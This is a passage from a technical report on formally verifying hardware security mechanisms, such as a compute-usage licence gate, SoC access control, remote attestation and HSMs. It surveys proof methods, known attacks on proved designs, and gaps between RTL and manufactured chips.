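Without these additions, the design has about 2,400 lines of code, the specification 280 and the proof 13,050. Running all the checks takes about 16 minutes. Rocq checks the argument that extends over all cycles, but it accepts the solver Z3's results for single cycles without checking them, so a bug in Z3 could invalidate the theorem. The translation between two versions of the hardware language is also unverified.

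Lau and colleagues discuss an optimisation that would break the isolation. The chip could label each cache line with the number of the current switch and ignore lines with older numbers, instead of emptying the cache line by line. With an 8-bit label, the count would return to its old value after 256 switches, and old data would become valid again. Tests and bounded checks could easily stop before that happens. The isolation property rules out this design because the property covers any number of cycles.

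The guarantee has gaps that matter for a security mechanism that has to run, such as a usage check. An enclave keeps its core until its own code releases it, so a malicious enclave can hold the core forever, and a usage check waiting for that core would never run. Lau and colleagues say that adding a timer would be straightforward. The time a core takes to empty its caches can also reveal information about the program that used them.

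### Out-of-order and commercial processors

All the processors above are small and run instructions in order. Chip companies have applied formal methods to much larger ones, mainly to check that they compute correctly. Gao and Melham mention that engineers working on the Core i7 replaced testing with formal verification for the part that executes instructions. They also describe checks of Arm processors against Arm's ISA, but only bounded ones.

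Faster designs also offer more opportunities for leaks. Duque Antón and colleagues cite tests that found a CHERI processor vulnerable, despite its capability protections, to several kinds of Spectre attack, which exploit instructions that a processor runs speculatively. The BOOM proofs described earlier are the main evidence that tools can deal with timing leaks in out-of-order processors, but they cover one core at a time.

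*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) extends a different kind of proof to a processor with several out-of-order cores. It reports the first such proof for a design that engineers can turn into a circuit. When cores share memory, one core's writes may reach another in an unexpected order. A weak-memory ISA specifies which orders programs have to accept. The proof is difficult because the cores reorder their own instructions, while the ISA describes them as running in order.

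The proof handles this by placing a simpler, in-order core between the circuit and the ISA. It starts with each out-of-order core alone. Whenever that core makes an instruction's result final, the proof runs the same instruction on the in-order core, so the out-of-order execution gradually becomes an in-order one. The team can then reason about how the cores interact without revisiting the details of reordering.

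Language-model agents did most of the proving. The team then translated the design into Bluespec, a hardware language, to produce the RTL. The theorem holds for that RTL only if the translation is correct.

This theorem is about what programs compute, so a program on such a chip might still learn another's secrets through timing.

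## Does a proof about one block cover the whole chip?

The licence gate's proof is about `enable`, the gate's output wire. It limits the compute unit only if no other wire can switch the unit on. Suppose an engineer adds an override so that the power-management controller can test the unit when it wakes from sleep:

```
assign unit_on = enable || pm_wake;
```

Software sets `pm_wake` by writing to a power-management register. If it writes 1 and never clears the bit, the compute unit runs without a licence as long as the chip has power. The proof of `used <= 4` is still correct, because `used` counts only the cycles when `enable` is 1, and `enable` stays at 0 throughout the attack.

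The property should count the cycles in which `unit_on` is 1. A model checker that treats `pm_wake` as a free input would then find a run in which the unit computes for five cycles with an empty budget. But the engineer has to know which wire actually switches the unit on, and the tool needs the RTL that drives that wire, and this RTL is outside the gate.

### Ways around a correct block

A chip offers many such routes. None of these examples requires a mistake inside the licence gate:

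| Route | How it defeats the limit |
|---|---|
| Another device on the bus | The processor can't write to the record of used licences, but a DMA engine can |
| Address alias | The record also appears at a second address, which the access rules don't cover |
| Debug or test access | A test mode lets software load any value into `budget` |
| Reset | Software resets the signature checker alone, which then forgets the licences it has accepted |
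| Clock control | Software stops the gate's clock but not the compute unit's |
| Power control | Software sets `pm_wake` |
| Configuration | Firmware forgets to lock the access rules before it starts untrusted software |

The clock attack is perhaps the least obvious. A "cycle" in the proof is a tick of the gate's own clock. If that clock stops while `budget` is 3, `budget` stays at 3 and `enable` stays at 1, while the compute unit keeps running on its own clock. The theorem remains true because no cycles pass while the gate's clock is stopped.

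Two access rules can also be harmless separately but not together. *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs* (2021) studied a system with two access-control modules and three peripherals. Module 2 wasn't allowed to write to peripheral 1, but a tool called Isadora found that its data could still get there by first passing to module 1, which was allowed to write to that peripheral. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, because a block with more rights acts on behalf of one with fewer.

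### Proving access control for a whole chip

On most large chips, an access-control mechanism in the interconnect decides which blocks may send requests to which others. In *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (2023), Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues developed a way to prove that such a mechanism works. They assume the attacker is an untrusted hardware block, such as a DMA engine in which the supplier has hidden a malicious function. The processor's memory protection can't stop this engine because the engine's requests never pass through the processor.

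One trusted controller sets the access rules. Before a security-critical operation, it classifies every block as trusted or untrusted. The outputs of the trusted blocks must then depend only on the chip's external inputs and on the state of the trusted part, which includes the interconnect. This is another two-copy property:

```
Assume at cycle t:
  the trusted state is equal in both copies
Assume from cycle t to t + k:
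  the external inputs are equal in both copies
  the access rules are set correctly in copy 1
Prove at cycle t + k:
  the trusted outputs and the trusted state are equal in both copies
```

Only the untrusted blocks can differ at the start, so any difference in the trusted part must come from them. The property requires only copy 1 to keep the correct access rules throughout. So if an untrusted block could change the rules, the solver could find a case where it does so in copy 2 and report the resulting difference.

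The check follows differences through the chip:

1. The solver looks for a difference that reaches a trusted output or a register that trusted software uses. If it finds one, the design has a flaw.
2. A difference may reach only a hidden register, such as a buffer in the interconnect. The tool records that register, extends the time window by a cycle and checks where the difference can go next.
3. Once a window reveals no further affected registers, an induction step starts from any state in which only the recorded registers differ. It adds any newly affected registers to the list. If nothing on the list can ever lead to a flaw, the proof holds for runs of any length.

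The tested chip has almost 14 million bits of state, so the tool leaves out the internals of most blocks. As in the BOOM proofs by Dong and colleagues, the solver assumes that a trusted block with its internals left out has equal outputs in both copies until its inputs differ. The tool then puts the block's RTL back in.

The solver can assign any values to the outputs of untrusted blocks, so the proof covers blocks whose suppliers keep the RTL secret. It should also cover the software adversary, provided all the adversary's code runs on untrusted blocks, because those values include anything a program could make a processor output.

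### Eight flaws in a modified OpenTitan chip

Mehmedagić and colleagues tried the method on Earl Grey, OpenTitan's root-of-trust chip. The chip has one Ibex processor and a few dozen peripherals, connected by two crossbars (switches that route requests). OpenTitan develops all the blocks itself and trusts them, so the original chip has no access control of this kind. The researchers added a mechanism that rejects requests from untrusted controllers to trusted peripherals. They also added an untrusted controller and an untrusted peripheral, and made Ibex the trusted controller.

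The method found eight weaknesses. Three of them show how an untrusted block can do harm without a single forbidden write:

- **Queueing.** Requests to the slower peripherals pass through a shared connection between the crossbars, and the mechanism checked them only on the far side. The untrusted controller could fill the queue and hold up Ibex. Giving Ibex priority didn't solve this, because its requests still had to wait behind those already in the queue. The researchers built a second connection for untrusted requests.
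- **A refused reply.** A block signals that it is ready before it receives a reply. If a trusted peripheral was answering the untrusted controller, the controller could withhold this signal and keep the peripheral busy forever. The fix was a buffer that always has room for the replies.
- **A reply to nothing.** Each controller's router counts the requests still waiting for an answer. If the controller had last communicated with the untrusted peripheral, that peripheral could send an extra reply when the count was 0. The router subtracted 1 anyway, the count wrapped round to a large number, and the controller could no longer reach any other part of the chip until a reset.

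The last flaw was in OpenTitan's original RTL. Mehmedagić and colleagues reproduced the attack in simulation, and the OpenTitan team acknowledged it as a security risk. The licence gate would have the same bug if it subtracted 1 without first checking `budget != 0`. An empty budget would then wrap round to 7.

After the fixes, the proof succeeded for all four groups of signals through which the untrusted blocks could interfere. These are the figures for the final run, on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory:

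| Source of interference | Time | Peak memory | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's requests | 6 h 41 min | 23.9 GB | 12 cycles |
| Controller's "ready" signal | 11 h 14 min | 25.5 GB | 13 cycles |
| Peripheral's replies | 26 s | 7.0 GB | 3 cycles |
| Peripheral's "ready" signal | 3 s | 6.1 GB | 1 cycle |

Every check that failed did so within five minutes, while proving the absence of flaws took much longer. The whole project, including the design of the access control, took about three person-months and 19 rounds of checking.

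This form of integrity is stricter than a usage limit needs, because it rules out even a one-cycle delay. Mehmedagić and colleagues describe a weaker version that ignores timing, but it would also miss attacks that block a trusted controller completely. For the licence gate, an engineer could classify individual registers and mark `budget`, the signature checker and the circuit that drives `unit_on` as trusted. The property would then expose `pm_wake`, because an untrusted block could use it to change `unit_on`. Genuine licences would still need an exception, as they did in the simpler noninterference property.

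### Spying through permitted requests

The property above is about interference, so it doesn't show that the chip keeps secrets. Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023), in *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, used a related method to look for leaks in Pulpissimo, an open microcontroller SoC. Their attacker is a program that takes turns with its victim on a single processor. The processor has no cache in which the victim could leave traces, but the attacker can use other blocks as spies:

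1. Before the victim runs, the attacker instructs the DMA engine to make some memory accesses and then start a timer.
2. While the victim runs, it sometimes needs the memory at the same moment as the DMA engine. This delays the engine, so the timer starts late.
3. When the attacker runs again, it reads the timer and learns something about the victim's memory accesses.

Other researchers had already shown attacks of this kind. Müller and colleagues found a new variant that uses an accelerator and a memory device instead of a timer.

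Such an attack can take thousands of cycles, but the property Müller and colleagues check covers only two. For the attacker to read a secret, it has to end up in a register that keeps its value until the attacker's next turn. The tool starts with every register outside the processor and the victim's memory, and checks which of them the victim's activity can change. If one of these can hold its value until the attacker's next turn, the chip has a leak. If it is only a temporary buffer, the tool removes it from the set and repeats the check. The proof is finished when nothing the victim does can affect the remaining registers. After a cautious fix, Müller and colleagues proved that the chip had no leaks of this kind.

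### Joining separate proofs

Instead of checking the chip as a whole, engineers can prove each block separately and combine the results, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each block's proof relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and other blocks have to guarantee them. For the licence gate, the parts might fit together like this:

| Block | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Licence gate | `sig_ok` is 1 at most once per issued licence | At most four enabled cycles per issued licence |
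| Signature checker | Nobody can forge a signature, and no other block can write to the record of used licences | `sig_ok` is 1 at most once per issued licence |
| Interconnect | Firmware has locked the access rules | No other block can write to the record |
| Power controller | None | The compute unit runs only when `enable` is 1 |

Together these guarantees imply the property the regulator wanted, `total <= 4 * issued`, where `total` now counts the cycles in which the compute unit actually runs. No hardware block guarantees that signatures are unforgeable or that firmware locks the rules, so the proof assumes both. The power controller with the override would fail its part of the proof.

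The method fails if a guarantee is slightly weaker than the matching assumption. Suppose the interconnect team proves that no processor can write to the record, while the checker team assumes that no block can. Both proofs pass, but a DMA engine could still write to the record. To prevent this, engineers should use the same formula as the property in the interconnect proof and the assumption in the checker proof, rather than two similar descriptions.

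Circular assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose the debug port stays locked as long as the power controller's override is off, and the override stays off as long as the debug port is locked:

```
Debug port:       if override = 0 in every cycle,
                  then unlocked = 0 in every cycle
Power controller: if unlocked = 0 in every cycle,
                  then override = 0 in every cycle
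```

Both statements are true of a chip in which `override` and `unlocked` are always 1, because neither "if" condition is ever met. Proving both statements therefore doesn't show whether the chip is safe.

Circular reasoning can still work if each block depends only on what the other did earlier. The engineers first prove that both signals are 0 after reset. They then prove that if both have been 0 up to cycle t, each is 0 in cycle t + 1. Neither signal can be the first to change, so both stay at 0 by induction. This argument fails if a signal can pass through both blocks and back within one cycle, because each block then relies on a value that the other hasn't yet settled.

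Mehmedagić and colleagues turn the assumptions behind their proof into requirements for other people. When a counterexample depends on a trusted block behaving incorrectly, the block's designer has to fix and verify it. When it depends on wrong settings, programmers have to show that the firmware never uses them. The method also allows restrictions on outside inputs, such as no debug requests during a secure operation, and makes the end user responsible for meeting them. That wouldn't work for a limit on use, because the end user may be the attacker. The hardware itself would have to block the debug request.

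*AKER* (2021), a framework for designing and checking access control on SoCs, also tests properties of the firmware and the complete system, not just the individual block. These properties come from 30 known types of weakness. Mehmedagić and colleagues object that such a list can't cover a weakness nobody has described yet.

### What the tools missed in 2018

At Hack@DAC 2018, a hardware security competition, 54 teams looked for bugs in a version of Pulpissimo. The organisers had planted many of the bugs with help from Intel engineers, basing them on flaws in real products, and the teams found others that were already in the design. The organisers then tried to detect 31 of the bugs with JasperGold and found 15.

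This was close to a best case for the tool, since the organisers knew what each bug was and where to look. Even so, they could write a suitable property for only 17 of the 31 bugs, and most of the bugs the tool missed were those with no property to check. The tool caught 67% of the bugs that could disable part of the chip and 60% of those that gave software extra privileges, but only 17% of those that leaked secrets.

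Bugs that involved several blocks were difficult because of state explosion. When the organisers loaded the whole SoC, JasperGold ran out of memory and crashed. They had to choose the relevant blocks for each bug by hand, which is much easier for someone who already knows what the bug is.

Other bugs didn't show up in the RTL alone. In one, the chip kept an encryption key in unprotected memory. Firmware decides where the key goes and which addresses the chip protects, so nobody could tell from the RTL whether the key was safe. The standard tools also didn't cover timing leaks, because they tracked where data went but not how long it took. The organisers found such a leak by hand in Ariane, another open processor. Ariane took a different number of cycles to reject a forbidden address than an unused one, so a program could find out which addresses were in use. A proof that the leak was absent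 would have had to cover at least seven modules.

Later methods have closed some of these gaps. Two-copy properties cover timing, and Müller and colleagues used one on Pulpissimo itself. Both whole-chip proofs described above avoid the memory problem by using short time windows, and Mehmedagić and colleagues also hide blocks that can't yet differ between the two copies. But each proof covers only one general property, so it wouldn't find a weak hash function, for example, which was one of the bugs JasperGold missed.

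Language models can now help write specific properties. In *ATLAS*, Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a database of known hardware weaknesses, each design's documentation and a map of its structure. They tested the system on 48 bugs from the 2018, 2019 and 2021 competitions. It identified the right type of weakness for 39 and wrote correct properties for 33. Without the database, GPT-5 identified the right type for only 13.

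The remaining failures include several of the ways software can bypass a correct block. In the 2018 design, the system produced no correct property for a lock register that software could overwrite or for an address decoder that ignored errors, though the organisers' handwritten properties had caught both. In the 2021 design, it missed a reset that gave every block full access. Tashdid and colleagues attribute most failures to documentation that leaves out the intended behaviour. The bugs had been public for years, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them during training, and results on a new chip could be worse.

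### Proof or emulation?

Rahman and colleagues argue that formal proof works best for local rules, such as access control in one subsystem, and that checks on a full system also need emulation. An emulator can run the chip's RTL together with its real firmware, operating system and drivers. DMA transfers, interrupts and changes of privilege then occur in the combinations they would on a customer's machine. Engineers can send the chip malformed requests, inject faults or add circuits that detect violations.

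Emulation might well expose `pm_wake`. If an ordinary driver sets the override whenever the compute unit wakes up, a monitor that compares the unit's activity with the budget would raise an alarm the first time this happens without a licence, even if nobody suspected the power controller. But a monitor on `enable` would miss it, just as the original proof did. And no realistic amount of emulation would produce the secret 128-bit pattern described earlier by chance, whereas a solver can work it out directly.

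Emulators are also expensive, and Rahman and colleagues describe practical problems with using them. Preparing a large design can take many hours or days, and adding security monitors makes this slower. Projects often share the machines and give priority to ordinary functional tests, so security tests may cover only the riskiest blocks or come late in the project. Engineers can record only some of the internal signals, which makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

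The proofs for Earl Grey and Pulpissimo weaken the objection that whole SoCs are too large to verify, though both chips have a single processor and are small compared with an AI accelerator. The objection that real software is hard to model is stronger for trusted firmware than for the attacker's code, which free inputs already cover. Trusted firmware must perform specific actions at specific times, and hardware proofs usually assume that it does.

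Engineers can test the assumptions behind a proof by turning each one into a monitor and booting the real firmware in emulation. For example, if a proof assumes that the firmware locks the access rules before it starts untrusted software, the monitor reports any boot that does these in the wrong order, and the proof then doesn't apply to that chip. If the monitor reports nothing, engineers know only that the assumption held in the runs they tried.

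## What if part of the mechanism is firmware?

Engineers can avoid some of these assumptions by including the trusted firmware in the proof. Most mechanisms contain firmware because complicated work is expensive to do in circuits. Checking a signature requires long calculations with very large numbers, which is why the checker uses most of the transistors in Petrie's off-switch blocks. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) consider hardware-only attestation too expensive for small devices. A manufacturer can also repair firmware after selling the chip, which is rarely possible with a circuit.

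Suppose a small processor with its own memory runs the licence gate's signature checker as a program:

```
last = 0        # stored in permanent memory

def redeem(number, signature):
    if number <= last:                return Error
    if not valid(number, signature):  return Error
    last = number
    set sig_ok to 1 for one cycle
    return OK
```

The licence numbers prevent replays in the same way as in Petrie's firmware design.

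The firmware can't be modelled as a free input, because the tool would then choose a program that sets `sig_ok` without any licence and report a violation. The claim therefore covers any software the chip runs except this firmware. Someone also has to show that the firmware works correctly, that nobody can replace it, and that other software can't disturb it while it runs.

Engineers can prove the firmware's source code correct, using a model of the ISA or of the programming language. The compiler and the processor then remain in the trusted computing base. As Rosemeyer points out, even the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel assumes that the compiler, the boot code and the hardware are correct. Engineers can instead prove the compiled binary correct on the processor's RTL, which removes those assumptions, but the tool then has far more to analyse. Or they can replace the firmware with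 circuits, so that there is no program to make an exception for.

### Verified code with a hardware guard

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues took the source-code route with VRASED and added a circuit that protects the code while it runs. VRASED is for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. It lets a distant verifier find out what software a device contains, even if malware controls that software:

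1. The verifier sends the device a random number, called a challenge.
2. Attestation code on the device computes an HMAC, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key, over the challenge and the device's memory.
3. The verifier has the same key and knows what the memory should contain, so it can check the answer.

The key and the attestation code are in read-only memory, where malware can't change them. But these microcontrollers have no built-in way to stop a program from reading the key and using it to fake the attestation response. VRASED's guard circuit monitors seven signals, including the program counter, the interrupt line and the addresses that the processor and the DMA controller access. If software breaks a rule, the circuit resets the processor before the next instruction.

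These are four of the rules, slightly simplified. CODE and KEY are the memory areas that hold the attestation code and the key:

```
Key:        G( PC not in CODE and read and address in KEY  →  reset )
Entry:      G( PC not in CODE and next PC in CODE
                 →  next PC = first instruction or reset )
Exit:       G( PC in CODE and next PC not in CODE
                 →  PC = last instruction or reset )
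Interrupt:  G( interrupt and PC in CODE  →  reset )
```

Under the key rule, only the attestation code can read the key. The entry and exit rules stop malware from jumping into the middle of that code, where it could use fragments of a correct program to compute false answers. An interrupt could expose half-finished results in the registers, or let malware move itself to a part of memory that the code has already measured. VRASED also has to keep anything computed from the key out of reach after the code finishes and after a reset.

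An earlier design, SMART, relied on software to turn off interrupts and assumed that this took effect immediately. During their verification work, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues discovered a delay before interrupts are turned off, which malware could use to compromise the key.

No single tool proved all of VRASED. The team combined several proofs:

1. They wrote the guard as small state machines. The one for the key rule has only two states, "run" and "reset". A model checker proved that the combined Verilog satisfies all the rules.
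2. For the HMAC they used code from HACL\*, a library of verified cryptography. Its developers had proved that the code computes the right result, accesses only valid memory and never branches on a secret.
3. They rewrote this guarantee by hand in the same temporal logic as the rules. It says that the code produces the correct HMAC if it starts at its first instruction and reaches its last without a reset, an interrupt or a change to the code, the key or the measured memory.
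4. They used a theorem prover to show that the rules and the code's guarantee together imply that the answer describes the memory as it was when attestation began. They also proved that anyone who could fake an answer could forge an HMAC, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning between hardware and software. For example, the proof about the code assumes that no interrupt occurs, and the guard circuit guarantees it.

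The remaining assumptions are seven axioms. Five are about the processor. For example, one is that the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction, and another is that DMA can't access memory without activating a particular signal. The other two are that the compiler preserves the program's meaning and that functions leave nothing behind in the registers they used. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state that openMSP430, the open processor design they used, satisfies the five processor axioms, but they didn't verify the processor. They had to trust the compiler because no verified one existed for such small processors.

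### Attacks on two proved designs

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) tested such proofs by attacking VRASED and Sancus_V. Like the chip that Lau and colleagues verified, Sancus protects enclaves, but it does so on the same kind of microcontroller as VRASED. Sancus_V is a version that lets other software interrupt an enclave. Its designers had proved by hand, for a mathematical model, that interrupts give an attacker no new way to learn an enclave's secrets.

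Bognar and colleagues found many attacks on the two designs, and each violated a property the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors, while others were more sophisticated, including a previously unknown side channel that uses DMA. The attacks work in a cycle-accurate simulation of the designs, which is the level the proofs were supposed to cover, so they don't depend on lasers, voltage glitches or manufacturing flaws.

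The underlying mistakes fall into three groups. The examples here are made up for the licence gate:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| The implementation differs from the model | In the model, every reset clears `budget`, but one kind of reset in the RTL leaves it unchanged |
| The model leaves out something an attacker can do | The model lets attackers control the processor, but they can also program a DMA engine |
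| The reasoning is wrong | The proof relies on the firmware finishing before another licence arrives, but nobody has shown that it always does |

Better tools can prevent some of these. Using a program to translate the RTL into the model, as was done for VRASED's guard circuit, prevents copying errors in that step. A theorem prover rejects invalid steps in an argument, but it can't check work done on paper, such as the translation of the HMAC guarantee into temporal logic. Missing attacker abilities are the hardest to deal with, because a tool can't check for attacks through a DMA engine that nobody put into the model.

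Bognar and colleagues published simple patches for flaws in the implementations, but they warn that these are ad hoc. The patches don't address why the mistakes happened and can't rule out others. The owner of a chip already sold with such a flaw couldn't patch the guard circuit or code in read-only memory.

Bognar and colleagues list three designs, RATA, APEX and PURE, that build on VRASED's published code and base their security arguments on VRASED's. They demonstrated one attack on a VRASED extension in APEX. They tested their other VRASED attacks only on the original design, but say the derived designs may be vulnerable too.

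In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues later reported another way to break the Sancus_V guarantee, similar to tactics used against Intel's SGX enclaves. This time, the proposed repair changes both the model and the implementation. Busi and colleagues believe that it restores the guarantee but have not proved this, because doing so would mean reworking part of the original proof.

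Both teams still think formal models are worth having. Bognar and colleagues argue that a proof can cover every case, but only for the model, while failed attacks give some evidence that the real system is secure but can't prove it. Designers should therefore have people attack even a design that has a security proof. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* recommends keeping the gap between model and implementation as small as possible. It suggests using proof assistants instead of paper proofs, and tools such as ALVIE, which builds a model automatically by interacting with the implementation.

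### From a short specification to the circuit

A proof about the compiled program running on the RTL closes much of this gap, because it needs no axioms about the compiler or the processor. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) develops such proofs for hardware security modules (HSMs), which are small separate computers that hold a secret and answer only a few commands. Certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt use HSMs to sign certificates, so an attacker who takes over the server can't copy the signing key.

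The attacker in these proofs controls the server and can set every input wire of the HSM and read every output wire in every clock cycle. The threat model excludes physical attacks, including measurements of power consumption or electromagnetic radiation.

One of Athalye's example specifications describes an HSM that stores a backup key and returns it only to someone who enters the right PIN. After ten wrong guesses in a row, it refuses further attempts. The specification is 17 lines long, but an implementation can break it at any level:

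| Level | Possible flaw |
|---|---|
| Program | The HSM sends its answer before it has recorded the failed attempt. The iPhone 5s had a similar bug |
| Program | The comparison stops at the first wrong digit, so its timing reveals how many digits were right |
| Compiler | The source code always takes the same time, but the compiler adds a branch that depends on the secret. This happened to Kyber, an encryption method |
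| Processor | Multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others, as on the Arm Cortex-M3 |

The second flaw makes a PIN much easier to guess. An attacker with ten blind guesses at a four-digit PIN has a 10 in 10,000 chance of success, or 0.1%. If the timing reveals how many leading digits are correct, the attacker can work out one digit at a time, and ten guesses are enough to find 715 of the 10,000 possible PINs, or about 7%.

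The first flaw could also defeat a limit on use. If the `redeem` program set `sig_ok` before storing the licence number, an attacker who could reset the checker between the two steps could use the same licence again. If the program stores the number first, as above, a reset between the steps makes the user lose a licence instead.

Strict noninterference doesn't suit an HSM, since signatures have to depend on the key, and an attacker reads them from the same wires that could leak it. Athalye therefore introduced a different definition, information-preserving refinement, which compares two situations:

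- In the real one, the attacker is connected to the HSM's wires.
- In the ideal one, the attacker is connected to an emulator. The emulator doesn't know the secret and can't see the specification's internal state. It can only call the operations that the specification allows, such as `sign(message)`, but it has to produce the right signals on the wires in every cycle.

The HSM is secure if some emulator makes the two situations indistinguishable whatever the attacker does, including sending malformed commands. The attacker then learns nothing from the real wires that the permitted operations wouldn't reveal.

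With the faulty PIN comparison, no such emulator exists. If the PIN is 1337, the guesses 0000 and 1234 both produce an error, but the real HSM takes slightly longer to reject 1234. The specification returns the same error for both, so the emulator can't determine how long to wait. If every comparison took the same time, the emulator could always wait that long.

The definition also requires correct behaviour. A short program called the driver describes which signals an honest user sends for each operation and how to read the reply. A user who follows it must get the result the specification prescribes, so an HSM that never answered would fail. People have to check the driver because it is part of the specification, but nobody has to trust the emulator, which is only part of the proof, like L, D and W in *Granite*.

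Athalye's framework for these proofs, Parfait, splits the work into stages so that the cryptography and the processor don't have to be analysed together. Its software part, Starling, connects the specification to the program. Its hardware part, Knox, connects the program to the RTL with the compiled firmware loaded into read-only memory. If the program leaks no more than the specification, and the circuit leaks no more than the program, then the circuit leaks no more than the specification. Athalye proved this implication in Coq.

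Athalye used Parfait to verify several HSMs, including one that signs certificates and one that hashes passwords, on hardware built around the small Ibex and PicoRV32 processors. The signing HSM on Ibex has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and its specification has 40 lines. The proof shows only that the processor runs this firmware correctly, so a bug in an instruction that the firmware never uses would not invalidate the proof.

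The `redeem` program fits this framework well, since an HSM facing a hostile server is in much the same position as a licence checker facing a hostile operating system. But Parfait doesn't support specifications that use random numbers, which would exclude Petrie's random nonces, though not licence numbers or his alternative based on a one-way counter. Athalye's signing HSM also avoids randomness, by computing the number it needs for each signature from a secret key and a counter.

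In Parfait, Starling uses the language F\* and Knox uses a tool called Rosette. No machine-checked proof connects their results to the theorem in Coq, so that connection has to be trusted. The processors are also simple, and Athalye expects faster, out-of-order ones to need new ideas. Each HSM runs a single application with its own memory. If the licence checker shared memory with the rest of the chip, engineers would also have to prove that the interconnect keeps other blocks out of the checker's part of it.

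### Trusted code on the attacker's processor

The trusted code often has no processor of its own. On CHERIoT-Ibex, for example, the operating system and the programs it protects against take turns on the same core. Rosemeyer checked compiled operating-system code on this processor's verified RTL.

The main target was the unsealer, which opens sealed CHERI capabilities for authorised callers. A program can store a sealed capability and pass it on but can't use it to access memory. To open one, the unsealer uses a special capability of its own. When it finishes, neither this special capability nor anything derived from it may remain in a register. The opened capability may appear in only one register, without the header that records its type.

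Rosemeyer expressed the program as a sequence of events in the processor's last pipeline stage, where an instruction can no longer be cancelled. Each property has the form "if these instructions complete in this order, the registers are safe afterwards". The unsealer has one path that succeeds and six that fail. An exception could also interrupt the successful path at any of its 18 instructions, so Rosemeyer had 25 possible exits to check.

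The property for one of the exits failed. If the sealed capability covered less than 16 bytes, the unsealer caused an exception when it tried to read the type from the header. At that moment, a register still held the opened capability, including its header. The developers at SCI Semiconductor confirmed the bug. The proof passes if one assumes that callers supply a capability with adequate bounds and permission to load, which makes the callers responsible for avoiding the problem.

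All 18 exception checks took less than three minutes each. The six failure paths took from 7 to 45 minutes, and the successful path took about four hours. For the failure paths, each extra clock cycle added about three minutes. At that rate, a program that runs for a million cycles, which is plausible for a signature check on a small processor, would take more than five years to verify. The trend comes from paths of 6 to 19 cycles and might not continue, but it suggests why Parfait proves the cryptography separately from the hardware.

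The proofs assume that memory always responds within one cycle, that every instruction takes its minimum time, and that no interrupts occur. SCI considers these assumptions fair in practice. The first would still need to be checked on a larger chip, where a DMA engine could delay a memory access. The properties also assume that execution starts at the unsealer's first instruction, so something else, like VRASED's entry rule, has to prevent programs from jumping into the middle of the unsealer.

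Rosemeyer's other target was the switcher, which changes from one task to another and has more privileges than anything else in the system. The proof took about three minutes and covers only a simplified fragment, a straight run of eight instructions that restores a task's state. It shows that a sensitive pointer ends up in a protected register and nowhere else. But it assumes that the pointer is valid, that the code takes none of its branches, and that memory contains no capability derived from the pointer. Verifying the whole switcher would require a proper model of memory.

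Rosemeyer believes this is the first verification of binary code running directly on formally verified hardware. Athalye had already verified compiled firmware on RTL, so the main novelty is that CHERIoT-Ibex also has a separate proof covering other programs.

### Doing without firmware

If the mechanism is entirely hardware, the guarantee needs no exception for trusted code. Sancus implements attestation this way. *CASU* (2022), a system that uses VRASED to check software updates, describes Sancus's attestation as very fast but requiring significant extra hardware for a microcontroller. The attacks on Sancus_V show that a design without attestation firmware can still differ from its model.

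A signature checker built as a circuit would need its own proof, which could be hard. Public-key signatures involve a lot of multiplication, and a multiplier was one of the designs that the model checkers failed on in the *SecIC3* tests. Engineers would probably need a theorem prover for this part.

For a limit on use, it may be enough to move only the most important rule into the circuit. Suppose the licence gate burns a one-way eFuse each time it accepts a licence, and refuses to load a new budget if no unused eFuse is left. Firmware still checks the signatures, but a tool can now treat the firmware as a free input and prove:

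```
total <= 4 * burned
```

Here `burned` is the number of eFuses used so far. If the chip has 100 eFuses and burning one always works, even malicious firmware can't get more than 400 cycles out of the compute unit over the chip's life. A real licence would have to cover far more than four cycles, because the chip could accept only 100 licences.

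## Does the physical chip behave as the proved design says?

Moving a rule from firmware into a circuit leaves less code to trust, but the proof is still about the RTL, not the manufactured chip. Software tools turn the RTL into gates, add test circuits and lay everything out, and then a factory makes the chip. A mistake or malicious change at any of these steps can produce a chip for which the theorem is false. Even a correctly made chip can briefly deviate from its RTL if a fault flips a bit while it runs.

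### Synthesis

Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist and rearranges the logic to save space and power. Engineers check the result with equivalence checking, which resembles the two-copy method for noninterference. The tool uses a solver to determine whether the RTL and the netlist can ever behave differently when given the same inputs. If every register in the netlist has a counterpart in the RTL, the solver only has to compare the logic that computes each register's next value. For the last bit of `budget`, this logic depends on five bits (`reset`, `sig_ok` and the three bits of `budget`), so the two versions have to agree on only 32 combinations.

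A netlist that passes equivalence checking behaves the same as the RTL in every cycle, so a theorem proved about the RTL, such as `used <= 4`, also holds for the netlist. Engineers then have to trust the equivalence checker but not the synthesis tool.

Synthesis tools make mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, tested Yosys and two commercial tools, Vivado and Quartus, on versions of the same design that should behave identically. In five months they reported 15 bugs, nine of which the developers confirmed as new. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) reports 16 bugs in three months. Some were crashes, which can't invalidate a theorem because the tool produces no netlist. The others were miscompilations, in which the tool finishes but produces the wrong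 circuit. *SynFuzz* (2025) describes an RSA encryption block that produced no ciphertext after synthesis. Any test would reveal that failure, but a netlist that mishandled one rare combination of inputs could pass every test and would still fail an equivalence check.

The proof tool also has to translate the Verilog, and it could mistranslate a line, in which case the theorem may be about a circuit that nobody builds. If the equivalence checker uses the same translator, it compares the netlist with the same circuit that the proof covers, so the theorem still holds for the netlist if the netlist passes. Engineers can also avoid the problem by proving the property directly on the netlist.

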